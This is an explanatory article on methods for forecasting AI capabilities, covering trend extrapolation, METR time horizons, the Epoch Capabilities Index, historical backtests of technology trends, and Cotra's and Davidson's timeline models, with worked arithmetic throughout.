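# Forecasting AI capabilities from trends and structural priors

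## Baselines, structural priors, adjustments and breaks

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, groups the methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends.

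Forecasters extrapolate by measuring a capability in successive AI models, drawing a line through the measurements and extending it. Most then adjust the line for their beliefs about the models, the tasks or how progress happens, so two people who start from the same line can make forecasts that differ by years.

### A capability that doubles every seven months

Suppose that today's best AI models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this task length has doubled every seven months for several years. If that trend continues, the length will double about 3.4 times in the next two years. That would multiply it by 10.8, to a little under eleven hours.

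That answer is a baseline, the forecast a person gets by extending a past trend with no further information. It is easy to produce because it requires no theory of why the length doubles, but without such a theory it can't indicate that the trend is about to change.

The eleven-hour forecast could be wrong or misleading. The starting measurement may be off, and if the true figure today is half an hour, every later value halves too. The pace may also change. Doubling every four months from now on would give 64 hours, while doubling every fourteen months would give only 3.3. Even an accurate forecast may mislead if the test tasks don't resemble real work closely enough.

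An error in the pace usually shifts a forecast more than an error in the starting level. A factor-of-two error in the level moves the date of any milestone by one doubling time, here seven months, however distant the milestone is. Halving the pace doubles the whole wait, so a milestone eight doublings away moves from 56 months ahead to 112. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry in forecasts from real measurements.

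A structural prior is a belief about the speed or shape of progress based on how progress is produced (its inputs, feedback and limits) rather than on the measured trend. Kwa and colleagues discuss some that suggest slower progress and others that suggest faster progress. The computing power behind the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2's release in 2019 and early 2025, and it is unclear whether many more such increases are possible within five years, which is a reason to expect slower progress. But AI systems that take over part of AI research would speed up the development of their successors.

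Neither belief changes a forecast until someone attaches a number to it. An adjustment is a stated change to a baseline to account for a feature of the model, the task or the conditions of progress. A forecaster worried about computing power might keep the seven-month doubling time for the first year and assume fourteen months for the second. The two-year forecast is then about 2.6 doublings instead of 3.4, or 5.9 hours instead of 10.8. Because the change is explicit, anyone can later check whether it made the forecast more accurate.

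### Doubling times and yearly factors

Growth by a constant factor bends upward on ordinary axes and runs straight on a logarithmic one. If h0 is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after a time t is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/T)

and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln h(t) = ln h0 + (ln 2 / T) × t

This is the equation of a straight line with slope b = ln 2 / T. A forecaster with a list of models can therefore estimate b by regressing the natural logarithm of capability on release date, then compute T = ln 2 / b, or about 0.693 / b. A slope of 0.099 a month means a doubling time of seven months. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, with T in months.

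| Doubling time | Yearly factor | One hour becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.3 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 10.8 hours |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 hours |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 | 116 hours |

The same change in a trend can look modest on a logarithmic scale and enormous on a linear one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.5 doubles the speed of progress in logarithmic terms. After two years, the time horizon is almost eleven times as long as it would have been at the slower rate.

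### Breaks in level and breaks in slope

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, after which the old fit no longer describes the data. After a break in level, the capability jumps once and then grows at its old rate, so the line on the logarithmic plot shifts upward but keeps its slope. After a break in slope, the line bends without a jump, and its gap from the old trend keeps widening.

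CausalPy's *Piecewise Interrupted Time Series (Segmented Regression)*, a guide to a statistics package, adds the two to a straight line as separate terms. The first is a step, which switches on at the break and stays constant. The second is a ramp, which starts at zero at the break and keeps rising. For the one-hour example with a break at month 12, these terms give the following lengths in hours.

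| Month | No break | Level break: a one-off doubling | Slope break: doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 9.3 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 21.5 | 26.3 |
| 36 | 35 | 71 | 210 |

The jump is ahead at month 18 and far behind at month 36. The two paths cross a little after month 21, when capability on both is twice what the old line predicted. A forecaster who looked only at the newest model at that moment could not tell which path it was on, yet the forecasts for month 36 differ by a factor of three. Telling the paths apart requires comparing models released since the break, and soon after a break there are few of them.

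Declaring a break lets a forecast follow recent events, but it also makes the forecast depend entirely on a short stretch of data. SAS's *Limitations of Intervention Predictors*, part of the manual for a forecasting program, warns that only the final level and trend carry over into the forecast. Once a ramp enters the model, the trend before the break has no influence on the prediction.

A break can combine a one-off jump with a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds both among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Structural priors can help forecasters judge which part will last. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility that training models to act over many steps had brought a one-time gain from easy improvements, after which growth would slow again, but they thought it more likely that such training would raise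 the growth rate.

### The time horizon

Forecasters of advanced AI now mostly extend trends in two measures. The first is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

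METR gives each model a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours of human work. Skilled people have done most of the tasks against the clock, and experts have estimated the length of the others. For each model METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of human task time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

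A rearrangement makes the curve easier to use: the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Take a model with h of 60 minutes and β of 1. On a 15-minute task its odds are four to one, or 80%. On a four-hour task they are one to four, or 20%. To read a horizon off a plot, draw a level line at the chosen success rate, find where it meets the curve and drop straight down to the time axis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general solution:

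horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.5, which gives a shallower curve, it is a sixteenth, so a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of less than four minutes.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements, and better results can lower one of them. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the stray failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. A horizon therefore depends on the choice of curve and tasks as well as on the model.

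The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, not by how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular task may be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

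### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend because weak models all score near zero on it, and within a year or two strong models all score near the top. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between them.

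The index borrows its solution from item response theory, a method from educational testing. Take the exam that serves as an illustration in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, with 200 students and 50 questions. The raw share of correct answers depends on how hard the questions happened to be, so the method estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions:

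expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, which Epoch AI calls the slope. For a single question, the left-hand side is the chance of a correct answer. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

A benchmark's discrimination, or slope, determines how much its score rises for a given gain in ability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Steady progress in ability would therefore look slow on WeirdML and sudden on ARC-AGI.

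The formula has the same form as METR's, but the two organisations estimate difficulty differently. METR uses the time humans take to do a task, which gives its scale a unit that people understand. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' own scores, and the resulting points mean nothing in isolation. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the fit covers all models jointly, new results can slightly change the scores of older models.

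The ECI uses a linear scale, so its growth is measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index began. If that ratio held, 15 points a year would correspond to a doubling every four months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted such a conversion directly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, using an earlier scale with units of a different size. In their fit, one unit of capability adds 3.69 to the natural logarithm of the time horizon. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, a doubling time of roughly four months. The conversion explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the models they checked. This is a correlation, and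 it could change as new models and benchmarks are added.

### From data to a forecast

Getting from a table of scores to a usable forecast takes six steps. Each involves a choice, and forecasters differ on all of them.

1. Choose a measure. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. The rate of change can depend on the measure as well: Epoch AI saw a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and none on a fourth that gives models few attempts and no outside tools.

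2. Choose an estimation window, the stretch of past data to which the trend is fitted. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of about 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those are yearly factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17. A long window averages over any break, and a short one may mistake a lucky run of models for a new rate.

3. Fit a curve. A straight line on the logarithmic plot is the usual choice, but some forecasters prefer superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and others a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. The past may not settle the matter. METR rejects the sigmoid for its own series because the data show no slowing yet, and a curve fitted only to the early part of the S can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

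4. Adjust. This is where structural priors enter, and a forecaster can also decide to leave the baseline alone. One argument for upward curvature needs no trend data at all. If an AI system could do everything that human experts can do at the chosen success rate, no task would be too long for it and its horizon would be infinite. A trend that reaches infinity at a finite date must at some point outrun any exponential. METR calls this a good argument, and adds that there is little data on exactly how superexponential the growth would be.

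5. State a distribution. Someone who puts 80% probability on a doubling time between five and ten months gets, for the one-hour example, a range of 5 to 28 hours after two years. The range is lopsided because errors in pace compound. Analysts often build such ranges by resampling the tasks and models many times and refitting the line, which captures noise in the past trend and no more. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty lies outside it, in future changes of the growth rate and in whether the results apply to real work. A forecaster can put possible breaks in by hand. Give 70% to the seven-month trend, 20% to a four-month doubling and 10% to a fourteen-month one: the median stays at 10.8 hours, while the mean rises to about 21.

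6. Translate the number into a capability that matters. Sarma and colleagues would have planners use forecasts to structure scenarios and not as single dates to optimise around, but a scenario still has to specify what the systems in it can do. Suppose the baseline comes true and a model reaches a 50% horizon of 10.8 hours, with β of 1. Its 80% horizon is then 2.7 hours. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and at 98% the formula gives 13 minutes. Even that last figure is arithmetic and not a measurement, since a logistic fit to a few hundred tasks says very little about failures that rare.

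## Testing trend forecasts on older technologies

Testing whether forecast ranges are well calibrated requires making many forecasts and counting how often the outcome falls inside the range. AI doesn't offer enough cases yet, since METR's time horizon series goes back only to 2019. Other technologies have longer records, which Farmer and Lafond (2015) used for a large backtest in *How predictable is technological progress?* They fitted a method to early data and scored its predictions on later data.

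They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 data points. Costs fell at very different rates. The natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year for transistors, 0.10 for solar modules and 0.02 for milk.

### A random walk with drift

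If y is the natural logarithm of cost, the model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant drift μ, which is negative for a falling cost, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. For solar modules K is 0.15, so in a typical year the cost ends up about 15% above or below what the drift alone would give.

An ordinary regression line treats departures from the trend as temporary, so after an unusually cheap year the forecast goes straight back to the line. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so the next forecast starts from the current cost. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. That average equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the intermediate values cancel.

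Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive in each of the τ years, and since they are independent their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is also off, because it averages only m past shocks. Its variance is K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². Together:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With ten past steps and a forecast five steps ahead, the first part (the noise) is 5 and the second (the error in the slope) is 25/10, or 2.5, which is half the noise. The two parts are equal at ten steps ahead, and at twenty the slope error is twice the noise (40 against 20).

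This assumes that the forecaster knows K. In practice, the forecaster estimates K from the same few data points. When Farmer and Lafond measure errors in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error grows by a further factor of (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of past steps. This factor is 9/7 for ten steps, 2 for five, and infinite for three.

### Why the usual band is too narrow

Statistical software often draws a confidence band around a fitted line. The band shows how uncertain the line's position is, assuming that departures from the line are temporary. It leaves out future shocks, and if the data follow a random walk, it also understates the error in the slope.

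In the example above, suppose eleven yearly costs (ten steps) follow a random walk and an analyst fits a regression line through them. Five years ahead, the line's standard error will be about 0.93K on average. The random-walk forecast has a standard error of √7.5 × K, or 2.74K, so the error band should be roughly three times as wide as the regression implies. The last column below uses the K of solar modules.

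| Source of the band, five years ahead | Standard error | Range at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Regression line only | 0.93K | within a factor of 1.3 |
| Random walk | 2.74K | within a factor of 2.3 |
| Random walk with autocorrelated shocks | about 3.6K | within a factor of 2.9 |

The last row reflects a correction that came out of the backtest itself.

### What the backtest found

Farmer and Lafond treated each past year in turn as the present, estimated the drift from the five most recent changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors.

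The squared errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. The explanation in the paper is autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's surprise to carry over into the next. The extended model adds a fraction θ of the previous shock to each year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

With θ set to 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones at nearly all forecast horizons, and the spread of the errors fitted too. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests reject. They say the series are too short to estimate θ reliably for each technology. The value of 0.63 may therefore partly reflect other things, such as breaks in the trends, which the data contain and the model leaves out.

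Forecast errors fell steadily as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 steps, as expected if rates of improvement are fairly stable. Whether to keep a long window after a visible break in the trend is a separate question. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though up to eleven years ahead the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The test for significant improvement used each technology's full history, which no forecaster at the time had, and it excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting from current trends doesn't know which ones are about to stall, so they can't exclude them.

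The best-known structural prior that might have improved these forecasts is Wright's law, or the experience curve, which relates a product's cost to its cumulative production instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with extrapolation over time, using the same five-step window. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods erred in the same direction by a similar amount. Cumulative production therefore gave little extra warning that a trend was about to fail.

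Even a well-tested method can give very wide ranges. In 2013, with 33 past steps to draw on, Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to keep getting about 10% cheaper a year, yet they put the chance of a higher price in 2030 at roughly 5%. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a tested method for forecasting technologies that spread along an S-curve. Its 90% range for the world's yearly solar supply in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, with a median of about 85.

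### Counting the jumps

The backtest does not separate breaks in a trend from ordinary noise. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked specifically for breaks in 38 trends, including bridge spans, chess programs, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking online, offering a bounty and searching for images of steep graphs. It then chose these trends because they seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, so they are not a random sample.

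The researchers measured the discontinuity at each new data point by calculating how many years it would have taken to reach that level at the previous rate, then subtracting the years that had actually passed. In their example, a measure was at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They recorded discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

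Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. These came from 63 events. Of the 88 discontinuities, 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the trends (32%) and came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser.

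The size of a jump depends on which curve a researcher extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Forecasters could have foreseen some jumps by tracking the right trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes how aircraft became faster year by year without affecting the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. When one did in 1919, the record rose about fourfold. A forecaster who extended only the record for ships would have missed this jump, but could have foreseen it by also tracking the speed and range of aircraft.

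### Can the count serve as a prior?

It is tempting to take 32% as the chance that a break will spoil a forecast. AI Impacts warns against reading it that way: since the group went looking for jumps, it describes its results as a "loose upper bound" on how common they are in similar trends. (It also studied some trends over short periods, so it may have missed jumps in those.)

The 32% also refers to whole histories, some of them thousands of years long, while a forecast covers a few years, and a random sample would not fix this. The same data give an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or a chance of about 0.2% over a two-year forecast. They also show that 1.4% of new data points are such jumps. If ten new AI models extend a trend over those two years, that rate implies a chance of about 13% of at least one jump. The data don't show whether years or data points are the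 right unit for AI, and the two estimates differ by a factor of more than sixty.

The threshold of ten years of progress causes further problems because it represents little change in a slow trend and an enormous change in a fast one. For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, ten years is 17 doublings, a factor of about 145,000. If AI models went overnight from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a full working month, they would be a little over four years ahead of the trend, and the jump would still be too small to be counted. The breaks that ruin AI forecasts are far smaller than ten years of progress, and Grace leaves the distribution of smaller steps as an open question.

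Grace also observed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until it jumped in the late 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. The link is partly a result of the method, because the first points on a much steeper slope will look like jumps from the old one. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it is still a reason not to assume that growth will return to its old rate after a jump.

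There is little direct evidence about AI. Grace examined two AI trends, in chess and image recognition. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 followed such a smooth trend that a point four years ahead of it stood out. In image recognition, the 2012 program AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years.

### Short series and moving measures

The error formula applies to AI more readily than any count of jumps does, and it shows how much a short history increases the error. A forecaster in early 2026 who looks two years ahead using only data since the start of 2024 has τ = 2 and m = 2, in years. The error in the slope is as large as the future noise. With data since 2019, it is only 29% as large, provided the rate has been constant since then.

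Frequent model releases do not reduce the slope error, because in a random walk the estimated drift depends only on the first point, the last point and the time between them. Monthly measurements would improve only the estimate of K.

K could be large. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier, and Farmer and Lafond fitted K as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year, faster than DNA sequencing, which had the highest rate in their data at 0.84. The fitted line would put K at about 0.92. A two-year forecast from seven years of data would then have a standard error of a factor of 4.4. For a time horizon that starts at one hour, the baseline forecast of 10.8 hours would become a range from 2.5 to 47 hours. But the line was fitted to falling costs and isn't very reliable that far outside its data,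 and the time horizon may well follow its trend more closely. METR's own data are a better source for K, but there are few data points.

Pooling also works less well for AI benchmarks. Farmer and Lafond got thousands of forecasts by pooling technologies with mostly separate histories, such as milk and transistors. AI benchmarks score the same models from the same few companies, so if one lab finds a better training method, many trends change at once. Ten benchmarks therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

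Testing a forecast also requires a unit of measurement that keeps its meaning, and Farmer and Lafond call finding such units a ubiquitous problem in forecasting technology. A kilowatt-hour stays the same for decades, but a television set gets better even if its price does not change. AI measures are more like television sets because benchmarks saturate and METR has revised its collection of tasks. Anyone can check a forecast of the price of a watt of solar capacity when the year arrives. To check a forecast that AI models will reach a time horizon of 64 hours, someone must by then have built enough tasks of that length and timed people doing them.

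## Forecasts made without a capability trend

A forecaster who has no measured trend, or doesn't trust one, can still estimate a date from structural priors alone. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, did this in 2020 and 2021, years before METR published its first time horizons. Ajeya Cotra started from the human brain and estimated how much computation it would take to train a comparable AI model. Tom Davidson started from the simpler fact that researchers had been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success.

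### From the brain to a training run

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts transformative AI. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which summarizes Cotra's method, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience.

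From this she estimates the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. At human speed, she reckons, a network would perform somewhere between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Cotra settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training examples, so her formula for the whole training run is

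training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the 10^16 FLOP per second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples. The constants are based on experience with existing models. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. It differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a finished model can do.

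Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. If training takes 20 trillion examples, the run needs about 6 × 10^30 FLOP at 32 seconds per example, 7 × 10^32 at an hour, and 6 × 10^36 at a year. Short horizons might be enough because a model learning to predict text gets feedback at every word, and much useful work, such as answering customers or writing routine code, may need little more. Longer horizons might be necessary if a transformative model has to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole lifetimes, and a model might have to practise it over months at a time.

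Cotra therefore split this approach into three hypotheses, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three more:

- The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach peak productivity. Cotra raised the resulting 10^24 a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.
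- The genome anchor keeps the formula but replaces the parameter count with the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra took 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each about as simple as a nematode worm and performing 10^4 FLOP per second, over 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^41.

The table gives her weights. The dates in the last column come from a simplified calculation explained below.

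| Hypothesis | Typical training compute (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight | Affordable from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2036 |
| Genome | between short and medium | 10% | between short and medium |
| Medium horizon | 10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2058 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2070 |
| None of these | more than evolution | 10% | not this century |

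The weights are judgements, though Cotra gave reasons for them. She thought it 90% likely that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. One reason was DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, which was trained with about 10^23 FLOP. The evolution anchor assigns more computation than that to a single second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals.

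Although her forecast doesn't use a capability trend, it does use the fact that transformative AI didn't yet exist to adjust the probability of low compute requirements. If a training run only slightly larger than AlphaStar's were enough, someone would probably have paid for it already, so she ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

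### From compute to a date

*Draft report on AI timelines* treats the probability that transformative AI is possible in a given year as the probability that the compute required is less than the compute available. The compute available is the money someone will spend on one training run multiplied by the FLOP per dollar. Better algorithms reduce the compute required.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's GDP. She also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, doubling roughly every 2.5 years.

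With those inputs, the largest run in 2025 uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By then, algorithmic progress has cut a requirement of 10^34 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^33, which is still about six million times the size of that run. Three doublings every 2.5 years shrink the gap by a factor of 2.3 a year, closing it in about 19 years, in 2044. Spending reaches its ceiling around 2047, and progress slows after that.

By 2044 the three cheaper hypotheses and half of the medium-horizon one are affordable, and their probabilities add up to 50%. Cotra's own, less crude calculation spread each hypothesis over many powers of ten and let algorithmic progress differ between them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounds the median to 2050.

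### The 2022 revision and the input that was most wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 60% probability by 2050.

One correction was to the FLOP a dollar bought in 2020, which Cotra had underestimated by almost a factor of ten. In the simplified calculation above, a factor of ten moves the median of 2044 by less than three years, so most of the ten-year shift must come from other changes. The biggest was that Cotra had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, and now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since that would quickly produce the remaining abilities. If the field had ten years of work left and AI made it ten times faster, the work would take one year. A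 model that could automate AI research also seemed less likely to need long-horizon training.

One correction implied a later date. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow in proportion to the parameter count rather than to its 0.8 power, so a model 1,000 times larger needs 1,000 times as much data instead of about 250 times.

Growth rates turned out to matter more than any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using a 2025 report card by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. It compares growth in effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year. The observed growth was 10.7 times a year, combining 3.6 times for physical compute and 3.0 times for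 algorithmic efficiency.

Her spending forecast held up well, and spending was hard to predict. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares it with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected spending to take more than eight years to double.

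The least accurate input was algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed growth of 1.3 times a year, and on a logarithmic scale the shortfall against 3.0 explains about three quarters of the total error. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown (2020), in which the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than the 2012 program AlexNet to reach the same performance, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra adjusted this down because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that no model can yet do. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment made the forecast worse, and even the unadjusted figure was much too low. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that efficiency had improved more slowly on an easy task like AlexNet's than at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic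 efficiency than on any of her other three main inputs.

Growing by twelve powers of ten takes 22 years at the expected rate of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at the observed rate of 10.7. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The short- and long-horizon hypotheses are seven powers of ten apart, which takes almost 13 years to cross at the expected rate but less than seven at the observed one. People argued at length about whether worms and genomes were sensible anchors, but much less about the growth rate, which mattered more.

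Cotra entered that rate as a single number, so her probabilities left out the error in the slope that Farmer and Lafond found important. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made this criticism before the retrospective. This omission helps explain why her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

This evidence tests the inputs but not the forecast date. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later model by Davidson, which builds on Cotra's, and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour because it matches current opinion. But current opinion could also be wrong, and nobody yet knows how much compute a transformative model needs.

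### Counting years of failure

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do virtually any cognitive task a person can, without estimating how much compute it would require. Davidson asked what probability someone should give AGI if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet succeeded.

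The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every possible chance of success per trial seemed equally likely beforehand. If an event has not happened in n trials, its chance on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), or one half before the first trial. Applied to AI with one trial a year, the rule would have given even odds of AGI in the field's first year, which is absurd.

Davidson therefore made the first-trial probability adjustable. Call it f. A forecaster with f = 1/300 can be pictured as having already seen one success in 300 imaginary trials. After n real failures the record is one success in 300 + n, so in general

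chance on the next trial = 1 / (1/f + n)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule back. To get the chance of at least one success in the next k trials, multiply together the chances of failure on each and subtract the product from one. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving

chance within k trials = k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

Davidson dated the start of the field to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that gave it its name. At one trial a year, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020, and 16 remained through 2036. With his central value of 1/300 for f, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

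A calendar year is an odd unit, though, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. A trial can instead be a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the compute used to develop AI systems. If research now grows four times as fast as it did on average before 2020, the next 16 years contain 64 trials instead of 16.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, 16 trials | AGI by 2036, 64 trials |
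|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 28% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 15% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 5.7% |

In practice, the first-trial probability f would also need resetting whenever the unit of a trial changes, because a 1% increase in research is not equivalent to a year. Davidson considered several trial definitions and first-trial probabilities and arrived at a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

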